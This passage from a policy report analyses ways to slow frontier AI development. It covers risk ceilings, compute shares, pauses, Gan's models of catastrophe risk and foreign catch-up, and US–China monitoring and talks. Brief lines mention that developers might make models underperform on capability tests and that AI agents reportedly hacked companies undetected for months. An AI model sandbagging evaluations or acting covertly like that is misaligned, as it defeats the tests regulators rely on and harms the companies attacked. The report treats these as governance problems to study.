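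The ceiling also depends most on judgement. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares would be harder to misuse in this way because they are the same for everybody. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doesn't know how to specify one that would be hard for a determined company to game.

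### Limits on chips, and when to start

A government could also restrict the supply of compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) discusses this approach. The AI Futures Project mentions that the United States could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industrial production. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would stop dangerous training by cutting off access to compute.

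Few companies can make advanced chips, so a regulator could count the chips more easily than it could inspect research. But a cap on chip production doesn't control how companies use the chips they have. A developer that gives 10% of its compute to capability research could raise this to 50%, and so do that research with five times as much compute, without buying more chips. The cap would also hurt hospitals and other customers who play no part in frontier development. It works better combined with rules about use than on its own.

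The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should begin around the point where AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether to begin today. If the United States can delay for only about a year before China catches up, it may want to save that year for the most dangerous period. But if officials wait for agreement that AI has reached the threshold, AI may already have passed a more dangerous one. Starting early with mild rules would also give officials practice.

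A law could reconcile some of these views by imposing limits only after tests showed that AI had reached a stated level. The tests would have to be ready beforehand, and companies would have a reason to make their models underperform on them. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a response to the July statement on behalf of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, offers 23 "low-regret" recommendations, meaning steps worth taking even if the feared acceleration comes late or not at all. Such preparation is useful whichever trigger a legislature chooses.

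### How danger builds up

In the preprint *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both low risk and a short delay. He uses the same judgements as in his model of the race, including 18 months and a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, but here the central uncertainty is how much protection safety research provides.

Capability starts at 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, and ends at 1, when it beats top human experts at almost every intellectual task. Its speed of increase is

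*v* = *φ* × √(*x* × *K*),

where *K* is the developer's total compute, *x* the share used for capability research, and *φ* how productive research is with the current model. Four times as much research compute makes progress twice as fast. Over 18 months at full speed, compute grows eightfold, which multiplies research speed by 2.8, and better models make the same compute ten times as productive. Together they raise research speed 28-fold. As a result, capability creeps up for about a year and then covers the whole upper half of its range in the last three months.

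By the same formula, minimum compute shares that cut the research share from Gan's 50% to 5% would reduce speed to √(5/50), or about a third, of the original for the same models and total compute. If the published safety research helped capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, as the AI Futures Project assumes, the speed would be about 45% of the original.

Safety research builds up knowledge that protects against later models as well as current ones. It is convenient to count this knowledge in halvings of the danger. In Gan's scenario the number of halvings gained per month is about

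*a* × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s*/0.05)) / 8,

where *s* is the share of compute for safety research and *a* its productivity relative to his central estimate. At the usual 5% share, with *a* = 1, one halving takes eight months. Devoting all compute to safety, twenty times as much, shortens this only to 2.9 months, because extra compute brings diminishing returns and some learning doesn't depend on it at all.

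The catastrophe hazard is then

(*w* + *g* × *v*) / 2^*Z*,

where *Z* is the number of halvings so far. The term *w* is the hazard of having a model of the current capability in operation. It accumulates for every month a developer spends at that level. The term *g* is the hazard of each unit of capability gained, which comes from creating a system whose properties nobody yet knows.

A slower pace prolongs the danger from operating the current model. Suppose operating today's model adds one percentage point of hazard a month and the step to the next model adds two. A developer that takes one month over the step incurs three points, and one that takes four months incurs six. Slowing down doesn't itself reduce danger in this risk model, so the slower developer faces less danger overall only if the extra safety research removes more than three points from the steps still to come.

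### A ceiling and a deadline together

Gan caps the risk of catastrophe at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month. At full speed, the companies would exceed this ceiling after about 13 months. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model alone would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would occur within eleven days on average.

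That is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve the danger about 5.8 times (2^5.8 ≈ 57). At 2.9 months per halving, this takes about 17 months even if all compute goes to safety. The deadline is 30 months, which is 18 months of full-speed development plus 12 months of delay, the time a foreign rival might need to catch up. On these figures, a regulator might be able to keep both promises.

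If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the same work takes 34 months and no rule allows both promises to be kept. The lowest productivity that could suffice is 57% of his central estimate (17.2/30). The true minimum is higher, because this figure leaves no compute for development. Each further halving of the ceiling also adds 2.9 months to the time needed to reach it.

Gan proposes that the developer stop capability research and stop serving customers for 12 months, and put all its compute into safety research. Its compute quadruples in that year, so it can then repeat its original research path with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, reaching every milestone exactly one year late. The other 87.5% continues to go to safety research throughout.

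This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan's central estimate. At 69%, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. At the central estimate, it is 2%. Between 57% and 69%, Gan cannot say whether some other policy would work.

Customers would get no AI services for 30 months under the policy. Gan calculates that they would lose all the value of those services over the first two years but only 13% over five, because services would later return at full strength and be worth much more by then. If regulators could be confident that safety research was as productive as in his central estimate, a version with smaller losses for customers would be enough. The developer would spend seven and a half months learning, then give 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers would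 lose about half the value of services over two years and 4% over five, and an 8% probability of catastrophe would remain.

The stricter policy looks unrealistic for a commercial company. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months regardless of the rule, which means 32-fold growth over 30 months with no paying customers. Investors or a government would have to finance that growth. The less strict policy also stops sales for more than half a year, and if the lost revenue slowed the growth of compute, the replay would take a larger share of the compute available.

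Companies that ran at the ceiling for all 30 months would comply with the rule but still have about a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe. The learning policies do much better because they stay far below the ceiling most of the time. A regulator concerned mainly with the total could set a budget for the whole period instead of a monthly maximum.

### Early or late?

The AI Futures Project wants to save most of the delay for late in the process, when the danger is greatest and smarter AI can help with safety research. Gan's model mostly favours an early delay. In the model, a 12-month pause at the start, with research compute switched to safety, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. This is because the initial AI system is not very dangerous to keep running, and the knowledge gained protects against the risks from all later systems. By month 16 of 18, the existing system is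 so dangerous that keeping it running during a pause adds more risk than the usual safety research can remove.

Amodei argues that weak models teach researchers little, which would favor pausing later. Gan tests this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, and finds that the best time to pause is still the start. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless for the strongest models, the best pause begins after nine months and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing at once.

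The learning policy is also much less effective when knowledge fades like this, and it would need safety research to be more productive than Gan's central estimate. Both the timing and the value of a slowdown therefore depend on whether methods developed on one model still work on a much stronger one.

### Fixed speed or fixed risk

A ceiling makes the amount of risk predictable but leaves the delay uncertain, the reverse of a rule about compute shares. If safety research turned out half as productive as expected, a developer that obeyed Gan's ceiling would fall 25 months behind instead of 12, and at a quarter of the expected productivity, 52 months. A government that feared a rival would be tempted to abandon the ceiling long before then.

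Gan compares the rules by their effect on the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points.

| Rule | If safety research achieves nothing | Range across ten sets of assumptions about safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | 5 points higher | 15 to 71 points lower |
| Early 12-month pause | 5 points lower | 21 to 68 points lower, with the freed compute used for safety |
| Lag on research models | 17 points higher | 36 points lower to 12 points higher |
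| Risk ceiling | Companies cannot keep to it | 74 points lower to 24 points higher |

The ceiling has the best possible result in the table and the worst in the final column. The lag does badly when research achieves little because it holds developers back late in the process, so they spend longer with dangerous models. Rules that move compute into safety research early are the most reliable of the four, at least under the assumptions Gan tried. This favours starting with compute shares or a short pause, which are also easier to enforce.

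A regulator can adjust a speed limit over time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how fast to let a technology advance while society is still learning about its dangers. According to Gan, the paper shows that a limit that adapts to new evidence gives the best worst-case guarantee, meaning that it does best when the regulator doesn't know how evidence will arrive and has to prepare for the least favourable case. For AI, a regulator might permit a limited increase in capability and allow the next one only after testing the current level, so development would slow automatically if the tests took longer than expected. The AI Futures Project would also adjust its compute shares over time, but in response to measured capability, which is a better guide to how fast AI is advancing than to how dangerous it is.

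### Compute that piles up during a pause

Bostrom warns that chips may keep improving during a pause. In Gan's model, a developer has four times as much compute after a year's pause, and if it resumes with the same research share, it makes progress twice as fast as it would have done. The AI Futures Project compares unused compute to dry tinder and worries most about international agreements, which could last for years and then collapse. It has proposed mutually assured compute destruction for that case.

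Gan finds that the extra compute can also reduce risk. Even if a 12-month pause at the start produces no safety knowledge, the probability of catastrophe falls by about five percentage points, because the developer waits with a fairly harmless model and then uses the extra compute to move through the dangerous levels faster. A pause that starts after about month 13 increases the risk, because the model the developer has while it waits is already too dangerous.

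This finding assumes that moving from one capability level to the next carries the same total risk however fast the developer does it. Critics of pauses have good reason to reject that assumption, because the evidence on review suggests that hurried teams make more mistakes per step. If they do, a sudden burst of progress could cancel the benefit.

A better answer to the objection is to keep some limits in force when the pause ends. If the developer may use only 12.5% of its quadrupled compute for capability research, it resumes at its original speed. This prevents the burst as long as the regulator stays in control, but not if the whole agreement collapses.

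### Safety research that nobody has measured

Every favourable number in Gan's scenario depends on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured how much that research reduces risk. Gan obtained his central value for this productivity by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's guess that careful regulation would lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. He treated the regulation as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to produce that reduction. His estimate of a slowdown's benefit therefore relies on an earlier guess about that benefit.

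Assessors may also disagree about how dangerous a model is. If one thinks it is ten times as dangerous as another does, their estimates differ by 3.3 halvings of risk, or nearly ten months of all-out safety research, which is most of the delay the deadline allows. A government that adopted a risk ceiling now could therefore end up arguing more about assessors than about safety.

The uncertainty is a reason to prefer rules that don't require a precise estimate, and it makes research on safety methods more valuable. For example, developers could record how well a monitor built for one model detects bad behaviour in the next, and how quickly new work restores its performance. These records would test whether knowledge gained from one model applies to the next, though they would not measure the probability of a catastrophe. In Gan's model, evidence that ruled out the lowest values for productivity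 would reduce customers' losses from 13% of five years' services to 4%.

Waiting for such evidence before slowing down would also be risky. The less productive safety research is, the more time developers need to make a given system safe. If the research achieves nothing, slowing down doesn't help, and developers can avoid the danger only by stopping or by building something less dangerous.

### Would speed limits protect the leaders?

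Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut others out. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

The details of the rules support part of his complaint. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for capability research, while a challenger has 20 and uses 18. Under a rule that leaves 5% for this research, the leader keeps 5 units and the challenger 1, so the challenger's research compute falls from 36% of the leader's to 20%. A challenger without a popular product could also break the law, because it would have too few customers to use the 70% of its compute that must go to serving them.

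Legislators could exempt companies below a certain level of capability or total compute, so that the limits applied only near the frontier. A challenger could then catch up most of the way, but would meet the same limits just as it became a serious competitor. Legislators could also set the research limit as an absolute amount of compute. If every developer were allowed 5 units, the challenger could do as much capability research as the leader. That would remove the advantage of size, but many newcomers could increase the total risk, and the regulator would have to lower each company's allowance as they arrived.

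Le Pogam's worry about officials applies most strongly to the risk ceiling, where a biased assessor is hard to expose. With compute shares, a company could still bribe an inspector to overlook forbidden research, but the AI Futures Project expects such corruption to be easier to catch because whether a company has exceeded its share is a yes-or-no question.

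## Slowing down when a rival country may not

A limit on American developers would not directly restrict Chinese ones. Opponents of pacing argue that China would keep going and take the lead, so the United States would lose influence without becoming safer. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, calls this argument "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. The argument is weak against light rules, such as requirements to publish a safety policy and test for dangerous abilities, which are relatively cheap according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Its strength against a real slowdown depends on how fast China would advance with fewer new American systems to learn from.

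### How a follower catches up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a foreign follower to his model of AI development. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, for example by copying its methods. Each month it gains

*a* + *δ* × *G*,

where *a* is the progress from its own research, *G* is the capability gap, and *δ* is the share of the gap that learning closes in a month. If *a* stays constant and the leader stops, the number of months the follower needs to catch up is

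ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*.

Suppose the leader stops when it is 60 points ahead on some scale of capability, and the follower is gaining ten points a month, two from its own research and eight from learning from the leader. The follower would take about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six its initial speed suggests, because it has less left to learn as the gap narrows. When the gap is down to 30 points, learning adds only four points a month, and near the end almost all progress comes from the follower's own research.

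Gan takes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, and both figures are judgements. His full model, in which the follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows, implies that learning supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share, and the estimate is sensitive to the assumed lag. In the simpler version above, with the same catch-up time, the share is 94% if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight.

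A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely. In the example, if the leader gains five points a month, its lead shrinks towards 22.5 points, the gap at which the follower also gains five a month. The follower overtakes only if the leader gains fewer than two points a month, which is what the follower gains from its own research. In Gan's scenario, a leader that uses 0.85% of its compute for capability research still finishes first, but by then its lead has almost vanished, which leaves it no time to respond to a surprise.

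### How far behind is China?

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated in December 2026 that Chinese AI was six to seven months behind American AI, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not closely follow the leaders' work. The first estimate relies mainly on Epoch AI's comparison of public release dates, which puts the average lag at about seven months.

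The second estimate draws on work by the Institute for Progress. The top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, counting compute the Chinese companies rent abroad. The institute calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has grown with compute in the past. It estimates that China recovers about 6.5 of those months through distillation, or training one model on the answers of another.

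These estimates are rough. The evidence on distillation is scarce and comes partly from experiments by the Chinese developer DeepSeek with its R1 model. Other estimates vary a good deal. Release dates may also understate the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead to account for this.

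It also suspects that China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months from following, because distillation is only one way to follow. A company that waits a few months can buy the same training data for much less, and it can hear about new methods or steal them. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist who rides behind the leader and faces less wind.

American companies are trying to make distillation harder. Anthropic reports early evidence that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI reports that the rate at which its testers recovered a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But resellers in China offer access to Anthropic's models through foreign intermediaries, and a coding agent's actions stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden. A Chinese developer can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running it. ChinaTalk finds that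 China has relied on American models most for coding, which is the ability that helps most with building the next AI.

Gan may underestimate China's own research. The follower in his scenario does as much research as the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute, whereas the 16-to-1 ratio gives China about 6%. In his model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a follower with 6% would do its own research nearly twice as fast. If the follower in the example above got four of its ten monthly points from its own research instead of two, it would catch up in about nine months instead of 12.

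### Limits on inputs and delays in release

ChinaTalk distinguishes two ways to slow American AI. A government can limit what companies put into development, such as compute or the use of AI for AI research. Or it can let them keep building but make them test each new model for longer before releasing it.

The paper predicts that the United States would lose part of its lead under limits on inputs, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a country that gives up a large share of its compute loses a smaller share of its lead. If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months, each halving removes about 3.3 months (13/4, because 16 is four doublings). American companies that gave up half their compute would still have a compute advantage worth nearly ten months.

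The stricter limits in the example of minimum compute shares would cut research compute from about 50% of the total to 5%. By the same rule of thumb, this tenfold cut would reduce the leaders' advantage by about 11 months, to about two months. China could not pass the leaders by imitating them, but it would be close enough to pass them after a modest improvement in its own chips or methods. The estimates therefore support moderate limits better than strict ones.

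Delaying the release of American models affects both countries, because Chinese companies learn from those models. If this learning saves China six months and American companies hold their models for six months longer, Chinese companies lose access to about six months of new models. The gap between the best models in each country would then stay about the same or even widen. A delay doesn't prevent theft or gossip about research, and it doesn't slow the growth of capability inside American companies, but it does give outside testers more time.

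### When domestic limits raise global risk

Even if the United States keeps its lead, slowing down gives the follower's AI more time to cause a catastrophe. Gan assumes that the follower races at full speed and builds up safety knowledge half as fast as the leader. The table shows the probability that either country's AI causes a catastrophe.

| What the leader does | If the first country to finish ends the danger from both | If both countries continue to the end |
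|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps to a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The risk ceiling and the lag on research models lower the probability of a catastrophe from the leader's own systems from 75% to 65% and 68%, respectively. But when a follower is racing, they raise the global probability of catastrophe, shown in the first column. Both rules slow the leader late in the process, which gives the follower time to catch up when its AI is most dangerous. Minimum compute shares spread the delay more evenly and do much better.

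The first column depends on the bold assumption that the first country to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field can make the other country's AI harmless, perhaps through a defensive intervention. Without that assumption, no unilateral rule in the table brings the probability below 86%. Sharing safety research would then help more than most limits. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the probability for a 12-month pause would drop from 94% to 47%.

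### What a mutual pause needs

If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, so the pause can last longer. Gan finds that a 12-month mutual pause leaves a 27% probability of catastrophe, hardly better than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. A 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7% probability, and the leader could not pause that long alone without losing its lead. But if both countries continue to the end after the 24 months, the probability is 79%.

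Each country still has a reason to cheat. Gan assumes the following values.

| Outcome | Value to a country |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and its rival doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

He calculates the payoffs by valuing survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, with control split equally unless one country breaks away. If both pause, for example, he assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe and subtracts 0.2 for pausing, so each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether or not the other pauses, so both race.

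An agreement can hold if three conditions are met. First, the threat to restart must be believable, which it is here because a country that discovers cheating prefers racing (1.0) to waiting (0.6). Second, timely discovery must be likely enough to deter cheating. A country that cheats gets 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and 3.2 otherwise, so with a chance *q* of timely discovery, its expected payoff is 3.2 − 2.2*q*. That falls to 2.5, the payoff from complying, when *q* is about 32%. Third, monitoring must not reduce either country's payoff by more than 1.5, which is what each gains when both pause instead of racing.

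The second and third conditions together determine how much warning time the countries need. Gan assumes that a secret programme has a constant chance per month of discovery, and that monitoring costs each country 27 times that rate. If the follower needs 12 months to catch up, a rate of 0.032 gives a 32% chance of discovering the programme in time. Monitoring then costs each country 0.86, which is below the 1.5 limit at which the agreement stops being worthwhile. The highest rate within that limit is 0.056 (1.5/27). At that rate, inspectors need 6.9 months to reach a 32% chance of discovery, so the agreement fails if the follower can catch up sooner.

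### Why time runs out

During the pause neither country's AI advances, but Gan assumes that both countries' stocks of chips keep growing. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more compute and closes the same gap faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started on the first day, 8.61 if it started after a year, and 5.74 after two years. If it started after month 18.9, it would need less than the required 6.9 months, even though the visible gap between the countries would not have changed.

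| Change to Gan's main case | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Never holds |

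If monitoring costs half as much, the pause's planned length of 36 months sets the limit. After month 31.8, the pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up, so the calculation no longer applies.

These dates compare unfavourably with those in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 and restart in 2040. A five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring than in Gan's main case, or terms that slow the growth of compute, such as a cap on new chips.

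Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and the dates change a lot with the assumed risks. His table of values uses a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40% if both race, but these chances are about 2% and 80% in his simulations. With the simulated figures, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart doesn't deter the rival. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous and the threat more believable, but growing compute soon shortens the warning time too much for the agreement to hold.

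The model also counts overtaking the paused leader as a decisive victory, but in the simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first. A country that cared only about who finishes first would therefore have less reason to fear a secret programme, or to start one.

Deterrence also offers only limited protection. Monitoring that gives a 32% chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2, far more than the 1.5 each gains from the agreement. A government that sees defeat in AI as a threat to its existence may well refuse to rely on the lower level of monitoring.

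### What inspectors would check

In the pause that Plan A proposes, each country declares its compute and makes its research transparent. Inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and companies may train models only in audited clusters. Gan adds training records that auditors can check. He draws on nuclear arms control, where a 1989 American assessment of the START treaty distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time.

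Counting chips is probably easier than checking how they are used, but the count would have to be very accurate. In Gan's scenario, a follower doing research with 1.7% of the leader's compute can catch up within a year, because it can learn so much from the leader's earlier work. A hidden data centre of that size could fall within the margin of error of a national count. Inspectors would also have to tell whether a declared cluster was serving customers or training a stronger model.

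Gan leaves open how well these methods would work. In his model, every finding is true and public, so there are no false alarms or disputes about evidence. He also leaves out the risk that the openness needed to prove compliance will expose a country's secrets to its rival, a problem that Coe and Vaynman, who study arms control, consider central. For example, an inspector who can check every training record can also learn how to train the model.

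The tools don't appear to be ready. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were still asking for help to develop them in July 2026. The United States and China have so far announced talks and a channel for warnings, which are much easier to set up than inspections.

### The US–China dialogue

On 20 September 2026, during trade talks in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks left out chip export controls. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the alert system in Washington later that week. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

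The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. The governments had scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site UDN. It is unclear whether the meeting went ahead.

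The alert channel needs a lot of work before anyone can use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and would probably need technical staff for this. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would run the channel or what would follow an alert. Domestic reporting would also help with a pause, because a government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't give a rival credible assurances about them.

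Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Even if both countries keep to it, the understanding covers the use of AI in war and does not limit how fast either develops it. Trump repeated in Shenzhen that AI needs careful watching, while his administration opposes what he calls "globalist regulation".

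Chinese officials have supported talks without committing to a slowdown. On 28 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to continue the dialogue and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reported that in November Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for more cooperation on AI and objected to treating too much of it as a security matter. When a journalist asked about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, the ministry's Mao Ning said nobody should form closed, exclusive circles in AI, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

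Xi came closest to the concerns behind pacing. In Shenzhen he called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Such statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of whether China would accept a pause or inspections. They do suggest that China would prefer terms it helped negotiate over terms set by a group of American allies.

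Chips are the most immediate source of friction. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to undo the damage. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University was more optimistic and wanted officials on both sides to carry out what the presidents had already agreed.

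Such restrictions could give the leader a little more time. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, and halving how fast it learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. Better security at American companies might therefore achieve more than tighter chip controls, and it would give China less to object to. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the limited results of the September summit may be near the most the two countries can agree on.

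## Ways to make governance decide faster

A government can change its own procedures, even though it cannot make a rival country slow down. Decisions about a technology involve five steps: noticing a problem, gathering evidence about it, weighing the values at stake, deciding what to do, and revising the decision if it proves wrong.

Speeding up one step helps only as much as that step contributed to the delay. If a step takes a share *f* of the total time and a new tool makes it *m* times faster, the total shrinks to

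1 − *f* + *f*/*m*

of its former length. Suppose a rule takes 48 months: six to notice the problem, 12 to gather evidence, six to weigh values, and 24 to get the decision past everyone who has to approve it. Gathering evidence ten times faster shortens the total to about 37 months. Even if the first three steps took no time at all, the rule would still take two years.

| Step | What can shorten it | What still takes time |
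|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Incident reports, evaluators who work inside companies | Finding harms that nobody has detected |
| Gathering evidence | Supervised trials, private auditors, software that sorts public comments | Waiting for slow effects to appear |
| Weighing values | Citizens' assemblies, AI that drafts common positions | Settling real disagreements |
| Deciding | Voluntary standards, powers delegated in advance | Votes, lawsuits and vetoes |
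| Revising | Fixed review dates, rules that expire | Learning whether the rule worked |

Several recent proposals address the first step. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. In November 2026, a panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting this to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would give developers 72 hours, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues.

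California's shorter deadline would save up to 13 days, but only after a company knows about the incident. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed in September, mentions AI agents that in some cases worked undetected for months to hack other companies. In those cases, better monitoring would have saved far more time than a shorter deadline.

### Soft law and coordinating committees

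Soft law covers guidelines, codes of conduct, private standards and other measures that courts can't directly enforce. It mainly shortens the deciding step, because an agency or industry body can publish guidelines without waiting for a legislature. Gary Marchant argues for it in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021). He recalls that 15 years earlier some people insisted that only hard law could govern nanotechnology. The United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology when he wrote.

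Soft law works best when a third party has leverage over the people meant to follow it. Scientists need to publish, for example, and leading journals publish stem cell research only if the researchers show that they met agreed standards. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled a database of 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised.

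Marchant admits that AI is a hard case because some guidelines would cut companies' profits. A company can also refuse to join a voluntary scheme. Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Frontier developers don't depend on journals, but they do need insurance, and Marchant suggests that insurers could refuse to cover companies that ignore the guidelines. Courts could also hold a company liable for harm that resulted from ignoring a well-established principle, but only after the harm had happened.

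Thierer, in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, calls soft law the second-best option and thinks the United States will mostly have to make do with it. But he thinks catastrophic, irreversible or directly life-threatening harms may justify immediate formal regulation or even prohibition. People who want to slow frontier AI worry most about these harms, so they can accept his case for soft law and still want binding rules for the strongest systems.

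Another problem is that nobody has an overview of the hundreds of separate programmes. In 2019 Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed governance coordinating committees, which would sit outside government and bring together officials, companies, campaign groups and think tanks. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) proposes putting the committees inside government instead, with permanent officials who regularly invite outside experts to review the technology and suggest changes to the rules. An outside committee can meet as soon as its members are free, but nobody has to act on its advice. A committee inside government is closer to the people who write binding rules, but more exposed to political pressure.

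### Review dates, expiry and trials

Reuel and Undheim complain that policymakers often write a law and then leave it alone for five or ten years. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found US agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once. If compute doubles every six months, it grows fourfold between reviews one year apart, 16-fold over two years, and about a thousandfold over five.

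Under adaptive governance, as Reuel and Undheim describe it, the first version of a law would set dates for reviews and create a shorter procedure for new requirements that the committees recommend. They criticise the EU's compute threshold for having no provision for updates, but the Commission can change the threshold by a quicker procedure. By April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. A law that grants a power to revise therefore also needs to set a date by which someone has to use it.

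A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators, because the rule expires on a set date unless they renew it. This suits a burdensome rule that a legislature passed in a hurry on thin evidence. A sunset clause is risky for a safeguard, since opponents only have to prevent a vote. In 1994 the US Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and it didn't renew the ban when it expired in 2004. For dangerous AI capabilities, a safer design would keep the rule in force after the deadline and require the regulator to publish its reasons for keeping or changing it.

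Regulatory sandboxes shorten the time needed to gather evidence. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator lets a few companies or agencies try a product or a new rule before it is introduced widely. Like a staged release, a small trial will probably miss a rare harm.

Reuel and Undheim acknowledge that quick revision can lead to shallow analysis, loopholes and uncertainty for companies, and give industry more chances to influence the rules. They would add timed periods for deeper study and public consultation, and let the old and new rules overlap while companies adjust. These precautions are sensible, but each uses up some of the time that the faster procedure saved. They also suggest that governments require perhaps 3% of AI investment to go to governance and safety. That would pay for a lot of evidence, but they chose the figure to match the share of national income that countries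 spend on research, which has little to do with how much oversight AI needs.

### Licensed private regulators

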